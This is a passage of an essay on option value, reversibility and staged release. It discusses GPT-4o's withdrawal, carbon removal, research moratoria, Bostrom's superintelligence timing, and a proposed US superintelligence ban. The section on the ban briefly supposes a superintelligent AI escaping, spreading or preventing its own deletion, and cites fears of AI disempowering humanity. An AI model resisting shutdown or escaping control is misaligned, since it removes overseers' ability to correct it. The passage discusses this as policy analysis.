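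Withdrawing a release can also become easier over time. OpenAI used the complaints to improve the personality of later models and gave users more ways to customise them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*. By early 2026, only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. OpenAI (2026), which had promised "plenty of notice", announced on 29 January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February.

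Even so, 0.1 per cent of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT in April 2025 would be half a million. Some users built their own versions of GPT-4o before it was removed, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. A good replacement and a gradual transition can therefore lower k, but they may not satisfy the most attached users.

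### Keeping control during a release

A developer can keep k low by releasing a technology in stages, because withdrawing it from a few people is easier than withdrawing it from everyone. The small trials discussed earlier were useful because they revealed harm, but a staged release can be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing from the first users.

Suppose that in the worked example k is 40 after a full release and rises with the square of the share of users who have the technology. Withdrawing it after a release to only half the users would then mean a loss of 10 instead of 40. The half release would still provide half the benefit during the wait, because the benefit is proportional to the number of users. We would learn the truth about the harm at the end of the wait in either case.

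| Share of users during the wait | k | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 |
| 31 per cent | 3.9 | 40.8 |
| Half | 10 | 40.5 |
| All | 40 | 37 |

The best first stage covers about 31 per cent of users. But if k rose only in proportion to the number of users, waiting would be better than a first stage of any size, because the expected loss from withdrawal would exceed the benefit. Staging therefore helps most when the difficulty of removing a technology grows faster than its number of users, for example because users connect their systems to one another or other companies build products on it.

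Restricting access can lower k without reducing the number of users. A supplier might choose customers who still have an alternative, or lease equipment instead of selling it. A hospital that keeps its old scanner can stop using a faulty new one sooner than a hospital that has thrown the old one away. Genus and Stirling list related advice from Collingridge, such as keeping several technical options available and building many small units instead of a few very large ones.

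Software companies use similar methods. With a feature gate, they can switch off one function without withdrawing the whole product. In a canary rollout, they give a new version to a small share of users first and return to the old one if something goes wrong. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) recommends that regulators certify such arrangements, but only if the certificate depends on practical tests, such as measuring how long a rollback takes.

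Buhai's recommendation comes from a model of why AI companies release many small updates and few major ones. In the model, a company knows more about its technical position than the public does. It can change that position with a "patch", which is cheap and easy to reverse, or a "pivot", such as a new base model, which is more expensive and harder to reverse. The company patches when its position falls to a lower limit, pivots when it rises to an upper limit, and does nothing in between.

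If a company with debt fails, its lenders may take it over and want to change course, which is cheap after a patch but may be expensive after a pivot. In the model, debt therefore doesn't affect when a company patches, but it can delay a pivot. The resulting loss of value is at most the expected cost of changing course after a takeover.

Buhai starts from the pattern of frequent patches and rare pivots without measuring it. The paper describes how to test its predictions with release notes and published evaluations, but leaves the data collection and estimation to later work. Its welfare measure covers only the company and its customers, so the model can explain why companies might keep small changes reversible for their own benefit, but it cannot show whether they do enough to protect anyone else.

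### Who pays for reversibility

Developers prepare too little for reversal when other people bear part of the loss. Suppose spending x before release lowers k from 40 to 40/(1 + x), so spending 1 halves it and spending 3 lowers it to 10. The developer receives all the benefits but bears only a share of the reversal cost and of any harm left in place.

| Developer's share of losses | Spending on preparation | Resulting k | Value of release to society |
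|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8 | 14.1 | 40.3 |
| Half | 1.0 | 20 | 40.0 |
| A quarter | 0.4 | 28.3 | 38.9 |
| An eighth or less | 0 | 40 | 37.0 |

A developer who bears all the losses spends the amount on preparation that is best for society, and release is then slightly better than waiting, which is worth 40. Bearing only a quarter of the losses leads the developer to spend much less and release anyway, expecting to gain 43.2, even though society would then do better to wait.

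A government can correct this by making the developer pay for all the harm, but only if the developer still has the money when payment is due. Aghakazemjourabbaf and Insley (2018) discuss firms that avoid cleaning up contaminated sites by going bankrupt, and cite evidence of this among American oil and gas producers. In a 2023 letter, the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, said that Louisiana had about 4,600 documented orphan wells, which have no solvent owner to seal them. The state estimated that closing them and cleaning up the sites would cost $400 million, or about $87,000 a well.

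To avoid this, regulators can require a deposit or other financial guarantee before a project starts, which EDF supports for oil wells. The guarantee lowers k by preventing the further harm that builds up while people argue about who should pay, although it does not make the work itself cheaper. It also gives the developer a reason to choose a design that is cheap to remove.

A guarantee can also burden developers. In the worked example, a reversal that costs 10 requires a deposit of 10, although the expected expense is only 2. A small developer may be unable to raise that much even for a worthwhile release. Insurance would avoid tying up the full amount, but only if an insurer can estimate the risk.

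### Does the prospect of reversal encourage risk?

Economists call it moral hazard when protection from a loss makes people less careful. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument* gives the example of a shop owner with theft insurance who takes less trouble to lock up. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that the term can also apply to any decision where one person gets the benefit and another bears the loss.

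Taking more risk is sometimes justified. In the worked example, a reliable recall at a cost of 10 justifies releasing a technology even with a 40 per cent chance of harm. But if the recall works only half the time, releasing is worth 11, compared with 30 for waiting. Without a recall, the developer would have waited, so trusting the unreliable one leaves the developer 19 worse off.

Climate policy offers the most evidence on whether people make this mistake. Carbon dioxide removal, which uses trees or machines to take the gas out of the air, would partly reverse past emissions. Researchers worry that the prospect of removal will lead governments and companies to cut emissions more slowly, an effect they call mitigation deterrence.

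Grant, Hawkes and colleagues note in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (2021) that carbon removal often replaces emission cuts in modelled scenarios because it lets the world meet temperature targets at lower cost. This substitution is reasonable if removal works, but removal may fail, so the researchers argue in Carbon Brief's *Emissions should fall 'twice as fast' in case negative emissions fail* (2021) for much faster cuts now.

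Markusson, von Rothkirch and Dooley (2026), in *Beyond 'doing both'*, say that mitigation deterrence could be causing the world to overshoot the 1.5°C warming limit by 0.3 to 1.5°C. McLaren (2020), one source for that range, described his estimates as preliminary and deliberately looked at plausible worst cases, so the range is a warning about possible overshoot rather than a measurement.

Studies of the public have found much smaller effects. *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal* (Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 984 American adults and found that reading about some removal methods made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly reduced support for emission cuts. The same four researchers returned to the question in 2022 and found very small effects or none, depending on the study design, according to the University of Michigan Ford School's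 *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*.

In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner measured behaviour rather than stated opinions. They showed advertisements from an American environmental group to about 340,000 Facebook users and counted how many liked the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. Overall, they found little or no sign that mentioning carbon removal or solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) weakened interest in climate policy.

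In one apparent exception, 2.06 per cent of liberals signed up after an advertisement about cutting emissions, compared with 1.17 to 1.32 per cent after one about carbon removal. Sign-ups among moderates also fell. But the fall was about as large when the advertisement warned readers not to be distracted by removal as when it promoted removal as an alternative to cuts. People may simply have found removal less interesting. A click is also a small action, as Merk and Wagner acknowledge, and is weak evidence of long-term behaviour.

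*Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* (Carton, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023), a review of the dispute, argues that studies of individuals leave out the political and economic interests that could use carbon removal as a reason for delay. An oil company might cite future removal to justify a new field even if no voter changed their mind. These experiments therefore give some reassurance about public opinion but much less about companies and governments, which make most decisions about releasing and withdrawing technologies.

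A countermeasure can also be worth having even if it makes people less cautious. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, model solar geoengineering, which counters warming but leaves the carbon in the air. In their baseline, the expectation that someone will use it lowers today's best carbon tax by about 3.4 per cent and raises the value of fossil fuel companies by 6.5 per cent. Temperatures would jump if geoengineering stopped, and they assume a 0.5 per cent chance of this each year, or 39 per cent over a century of use. Welfare is still higher with geoengineering than without it, but it can be lower if a sudden stop is much more likely and does great damage even at moderate carbon levels.

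Markusson and colleagues recommend separate targets for carbon removal and emissions cuts, so that no one can use promises of removal to hide a failure to cut emissions. Regulators could treat releases similarly, giving a developer no credit for a recall plan until someone has shown that it works.

### Would those who can reverse a release do so?

An option to reverse a release has value only if its holder will use it. If the harm L is 100 and the reversal cost k is 40, a developer who pays the whole cost has a reason to reverse the release only if they also bear at least 40 per cent of the harm. If preparing for reversal lowers k to 10, this threshold falls to 10 per cent, so preparation also makes the developer more likely to reverse the release.

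Even a developer who intends to undo a project may keep putting it off. Zhao and Zilberman find that discounting can encourage people to develop now and restore later. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, restoration that will cost 100 in thirty years has a present value of only 31. Yang and Davis, in *Natural Resource Extraction with Reversible Stock Pollution*, find that mining firms delay restoration as long as possible if their only obligation is to restore the land after a mine closes. If a firm also has to pay for the damage as it occurs, delay can become more expensive than prompt restoration. Postponing restoration that costs 100 saves the firm about 4 a year, so restoring promptly is cheaper if the annual charge is higher than that. In some of Yang and Davis's simulations, firms facing a charge for damage wanted to restore the land as quickly as they could.

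Progress in reversing a harm can also encourage more of it, which delays full reversal. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, a breakthrough in carbon removal lowers the price of emitting carbon, which encourages new emissions. These can offset part of the removal and prolong the world's dependence on geoengineering, even though the technology to end that dependence exists.

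## When does partial reversibility favour release, a pause or a ban?

In the worked example so far, a pause ends on the day everyone learns whether the technology is harmful. Evidence is rarely that conclusive, so whoever imposes a pause usually has to decide how low the remaining risk must be before ending it. The pause may also end too early or continue after it is no longer needed.

### How much risk can remain when a pause ends?

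Suppose that research has finished and the probability of harm is now q. Releasing the technology brings B with probability 1 − q and a loss of L with probability q, while never releasing it is worth 0. Release is then worthwhile if

q < B/(B + L)

With B at 50 and L at 100, the limit is one third. If the developer can undo the harm at a cost of 10 before it does damage, that 10 replaces L and the limit rises to about 83 per cent. If reversal can fail, k + (1 − s)L replaces L, as in the earlier calculation of how reliable a recall must be. The table shows the highest acceptable q when attempting reversal costs 10.

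| Loss if harmful (L) | No reversal | Works 90% of the time | Works 99% of the time | Always works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 71% | 82% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 31% | 71% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.7% | 31% | 83% |

In the bottom row, research on an irreversible technology would have to cut the risk from 20 per cent to 0.5 per cent before release was worthwhile. If reversal worked 99 per cent of the time, the original risk would already be below the limit.

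The limit applies when nobody expects to learn more. While evidence is still coming in, a longer pause may be better than release even if the risk is below the limit. Let another year of waiting cost people 5 in lost benefits, and let d be the chance that the year's research reveals the harm if there is any. For an irreversible technology that the developer would otherwise release, the extra year is worthwhile if

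q × d × L > 5

With L at 100 and an even chance of detection, this means any risk above 10 per cent. If the chance of detection is only one in ten, the risk must exceed 50 per cent, which is already above the limit for release. A pause should therefore end sooner when research has slowed, even if the risk is the same. If reversal always works at a cost of 10, another year with an even chance of detection is never worth 5.

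A risk above the limit does not by itself justify a permanent ban. If q is 40 per cent and release is irreversible, doing another year of research and then releasing if no harm appears is still worth 10, even if the research has only an even chance of detecting harm.

Reversibility thus weakens the case for waiting over releasing, and the case for a ban over a pause. A permanent ban is best only if the risk will always stay above the limit. Fewer technologies meet that condition when the limit is 83 per cent than when it is 33 per cent.

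### A pause that lapses and a ban that stays

In the worked example, a ban that nobody ever lifts is worth 0, and one that the legislature reliably repeals if the technology proves harmless is worth 40. Most real bans fall between these two. Let c now stand for the value lost in repealing a ban once the technology has proved harmless, including benefits lost while legislators delay. Let l be the probability that a pause lapses before it is known whether the technology is harmless, in which case the developer releases it at once.

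The ban is worth (1 − p)B minus the expected cost of repeal. The pause is worth (1 − p)B minus the expected loss from a lapse. The ban is therefore better if

(1 − p) × min(c, B) < l × (p × min(k, L) − b)

The smaller of c and B appears on the left because nobody will repeal a ban if repeal costs more than the technology is worth. The bracket on the right is what society loses by releasing too early, minus the benefit of having the technology during the wait.

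The next table uses a repeal cost of 10 and a 30 per cent chance of a lapse.

| | Release now | Pause | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 100, no reversal | 25 | 35.5 | 32 |
| L = 1,000, no reversal | −155 | −18.5 | 32 |
| L = 1,000, reversal costs 40 | 37 | 39.1 | 32 |
| L = 1,000, reversal costs 10 | 43 | 40.9 | 32 |

The ban has the same value in every row because it keeps a harmful technology out of use, however large the harm would be. A larger loss lowers the value of the pause, which protects people only while it lasts. In the second row, the pause is worth even less than a ban that nobody ever repeals. If reversal costs 40, the pause is again the best policy, and if it costs less than 25, release is best.

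The chance of a lapse matters most when the harm is severe and irreversible. The ban is better only if that chance exceeds 53 per cent when L is 100, but the threshold falls to 4 per cent when L is 1,000. The repeal cost has less influence because it can never count for more than B. In the third row, the ban would again be better than the pause if reversal worked less than about 88 per cent of the time.

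The most important assumption is that the technology will be released if the pause lapses. When L is 1,000 and nobody can reverse the release, a developer who bore all the harm would keep waiting after the pause ended, so the lapse would do no damage. The ban is the best option in that row because the developer does not bear the loss, or because there are several developers and one of them will go ahead.

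The condition also assumes that nobody evades the ban or repeals it too early. If legislators might repeal it under pressure before the answer arrives, the choice depends roughly on how much more likely the pause is to lapse early than the ban is to be repealed early. The condition further assumes that the repeal cost is certain. A 20 per cent chance that the ban is never repealed would reduce the ban's value by the same amount, 8.

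A ban, unlike a pause, may also stop the research that could show the technology to be harmless. Nobody would then have grounds to repeal the ban, so its value would be 0. In that case, the pause is better by 35.5 when L is 100, but the ban is still better by 18.5 when L is 1,000.

A government can make a pause less likely to lapse by tying its end to stated evidence instead of a date. The pause is then closer to a ban, because nobody may ever produce that evidence. A temporary restriction also ranked above a permanent one at baseline in Commey's model of AI release, but the reason there was the growing supply of substitutes.

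### How real restraints have ended

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to hold off on two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that one kind would give bacteria a type of resistance gene they did not already have. The other would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that can copy themselves inside bacteria. Berg later told *Discover* that his group did not know whether there was any danger.

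The letter also called for a meeting, so the moratorium had a planned point of review. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those guidelines in July 1976.

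Scientists had learned little about the size of the hazard in seven months of waiting, but they now had a plan for containing it. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories, and some would need weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside one. In the worked example's terms, these precautions made an accident easier to stop, even though no one knew whether p was high or low. The NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as experiments continued without the feared accidents. Most of the learning came from using the technology under containment after the moratorium had ended.

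The US government's pause on gain-of-function research lasted longer. In October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Officials later let about half of the affected projects resume, so the pause held up less research. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific produced a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages. Its analysts could rank experiments by risk, but they found that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict how often an accident would infect someone.

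The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the US health department introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. As with recombinant DNA, the pause ended because officials had a procedure, although the main question about the risk was still open. After the Covid-19 pandemic, critics argued that the review covered too few projects, and in 2024 the government issued a broader policy. In May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials replaced the policy, which they had 120 days to do. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so the suspension had already lasted longer than the four months planned.

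A funding rule is fairly easy to reverse in either direction, but the research it covers is not, because officials cannot withdraw a published method for making a virus more contagious.

The ban on heritable changes to the human genome has lasted much longer than either pause. The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty in force since 1999, forbids its members to allow such changes, and the ban has no end date. *Trust in Science* describes how scientists responded when CRISPR-Cas9 made the changes much easier to attempt, following the same sequence as in the 1970s: informal discussions, a published call to ban some uses, and then a larger conference.

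Researchers have since learned a good deal in the laboratory. In 2020, for example, one group found that cutting an embryo's DNA with Cas9 could remove a whole chromosome. But the treaty did not prevent use elsewhere. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born in China from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. A Council of Europe committee re-examined the ban in 2021 and concluded that the conditions for changing it had not been met.

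The evidence alone would justify keeping the ban on heritable genome editing for now, because parents cannot undo an edit once their child has inherited it. But many supporters of the ban object to heritable changes even if they are safe. Proof of safety would not persuade them to support repeal, so in the ban-or-pause condition the repeal cost may well exceed B. A government that expects to want the technology later should therefore consider why people support a ban as well as how to repeal it.

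### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. AGI is AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed that level. His analysis is person-affecting, meaning it counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to prevent most such deaths, so waiting also causes irreversible losses.

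His simplest calculation has the same form as the limit for ending a pause. It assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it goes well. Launching it therefore gains 1,360 years if it goes well and loses 40 if it kills everyone. Average life expectancy rises as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1,360/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

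That figure compares launching now with never launching. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also calculates how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk, which gives much stricter limits on the risk at launch. By the paper's formulas, if research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. If research halves the risk each year, the best time is when it has fallen to about 3 per cent. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, the wait would be eight months in the first case and 2.6 years in the second.

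Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is developed, when researchers can study the actual system. In one of his scenarios, reaching AGI takes ten years at normal speed, and research during that time cuts the risk by 5 per cent a year. Once AGI exists, the rate is 70 per cent a year for 3.6 months, then 25 per cent for a year, and then lower. The figures below follow from his assumptions, with an initial risk of 20 per cent and developers who can skip the ten years.

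| Course | Launch after | Risk of killing everyone | Share of people alive today who live past a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop at once, then pause | 1.3 years | 10.5% | 87% |
| Develop at once, but the pause fails | 0 years | 20% | 80% |
| Develop at normal speed, no pause | 10 years | 12% | 69% |
| Develop at normal speed, then pause | 10.3 years | 8.3% | 71% |

On the person-affecting view, hurrying is better even if the pause fails, because more than a fifth of the people alive today would die during ten years of normal development. If the main aim is to prevent human extinction, normal development followed by a pause is best, and hurrying followed by a failed pause is by far the worst. Hurrying lowers the risk of extinction compared with normal development and no pause only if the pause has less than about a 16 per cent chance of failing.

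Bostrom treats the launch as completely irreversible, but his plan relies on developers being able to hold back a finished system. The pause fails if a rival launches first or someone steals the system. His recommendation to hurry therefore depends more on whose lives count than on reversibility.

Critics reject the person-affecting view because it leaves out everyone who might live later. In Bostrom's model, a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of one person in five, although only the first could end humanity. Suppose that without superintelligence humanity would continue at its present size for 10,000 years. Extinction would then destroy about 10,000 years of future human life per person alive today, and the 97 per cent limit would fall to 12 per cent. This excludes any benefits of superintelligence to later generations, which would raise the limit.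 Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be best if future people count, as he argued in 2003, but he leaves that analysis for later work.

In his model, most of the value of waiting comes from making the system safer, and little of it is quasi-option value. When he adds tests that reveal how risky the system is, expected welfare rises by less than 4 per cent in every scenario. He attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. Testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another, adjustments that a fixed date would not allow.

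*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as a short moratorium becoming permanent. Bostrom thinks this is least likely when the leading developer uses up its lead, since such a pause ends once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, especially if it grew out of a movement against AI in general. A strictly enforced international prohibition would be the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

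Under the ban-or-pause condition, choosing among these arrangements means weighing the chance that one lapses against how hard it would be to repeal. The developer's own pause is the easiest to end and the most likely to end too soon. Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, so a lead might not provide even the 1.3 years in the table.

### The case for prohibition

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which has not become law. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would ban superintelligence permanently, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had established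 safety rules and a process for reviewing models.

Supporters of a ban on artificial superintelligence doubt that a mistake could be corrected. The bill's sponsors argue in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) that companies are already losing control of their systems and have not kept earlier promises to stop if that happened. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes several supporters who work at AI companies. One of them, Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

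For someone who believes this, the condition strongly favours a ban. Suppose the probability of harm is 60 per cent, the loss is 10,000 and irreversible, and B and b stay at 50 and 5. If a pause has more than about a one-in-300 chance of lapsing, it is worse than a permanent ban. No repeal cost could change that, since the calculation already assumes that the ban lasts for ever. A critic of this conclusion would have to dispute the probability, the loss, the irreversibility or the enforceability of the ban.

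The bill provides for one kind of reversal, because the new regulator would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This could work if the system is still on known machines and cannot prevent its own deletion, but it offers little protection once the system has escaped or spread. The provision is therefore useful mainly in the cases where a ban is least necessary.

The scope of the ban matters as well, because a narrow ban on systems nobody has built would do much less harm than a ban on systems people already use. The bill also covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that one such trait is the ability to automate AI research, and that the sponsors have said today's models can do this. On that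 reading, the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Users would lose benefits they already have, and some would probably resist, as ChatGPT users did when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

The bill's pause ends when an administrative condition is met. The regulator could finish its rules while the risk was still above the limit for release, or, if Congress did not fund the regulator, the pause could continue for years after the risk had fallen. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and obtain approval before deploying it publicly. An early end to the pause is therefore less worrying than it sounds, because case-by-case controls would replace the general halt, as they did for recombinant DNA.

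A prohibition can also include conditions for lifting it. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes an earlier appeal by AI scientists and technology leaders for a ban on superintelligence "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe, and strong public support. Under the definitions used here, that is a pause with a demanding condition. It would be unlikely to lapse by accident and would give legislators an agreed reason to end it, but a few prominent dissenters might be enough to keep it in force. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against AI that designs better AI, describing it as a restriction until people have better control of the situation.

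A domestic ban prevents the harm only if nobody builds the same technology abroad. The bill would therefore make international agreements a goal of US policy. Roll Call reports that some in the technology industry oppose a mandatory pause without such an agreement.

### Would option value have delayed the industrial revolution?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, objects to using option value as an argument for slowing AI. He argues that every action is irreversible in some sense, and that large changes are usually harder to undo than small ones. The option-value argument therefore seems to support delaying all large changes, including the industrial revolution, which most people are glad nobody delayed.

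The objection succeeds against anyone who argues from irreversibility alone. But quasi-option value also requires a prospect of learning, and a planner in 1760 had very little. Ten more years without steam engines would not have revealed how coal smoke would affect people's lungs in large cities. The chemist Svante Arrhenius did not estimate how much carbon dioxide could warm the planet until 1896, and few planners would have accepted more than a century of poverty to wait for his result. If a decade of waiting had a 2 per cent chance of revealing the harm in the worked example, the planner would gain 0.4 on average from waiting and lose 5, so going ahead would have been the better choice under the theory.

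Barnett's argument also treats a large change as a single decision. Industrialisation spread region by region over many decades, and people could correct some of its harms. Britain greatly reduced urban smoke after the Clean Air Act of 1956, but the build-up of carbon dioxide is proving much harder to reverse. Anyone making an option-value argument in 1760 would have needed to tell these two kinds of harm apart, which nobody could then do.

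Industrialisation turned out well for most people, but that is weak evidence about whether caution would have been reasonable beforehand, just as winning a bet does not show that the odds were good. Still, given Barnett's example, those who want to delay AI need to say what they would learn. They can reply that researchers can study an AI system before anyone deploys it, whereas nobody could study an industrial economy before it existed. The strength of this reply depends on how much such research would reveal. With the original figures and an irreversible release, waiting is better only if it has more than a 25 per cent chance of revealing the harm. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, a chance above 2.5 per cent is enough.
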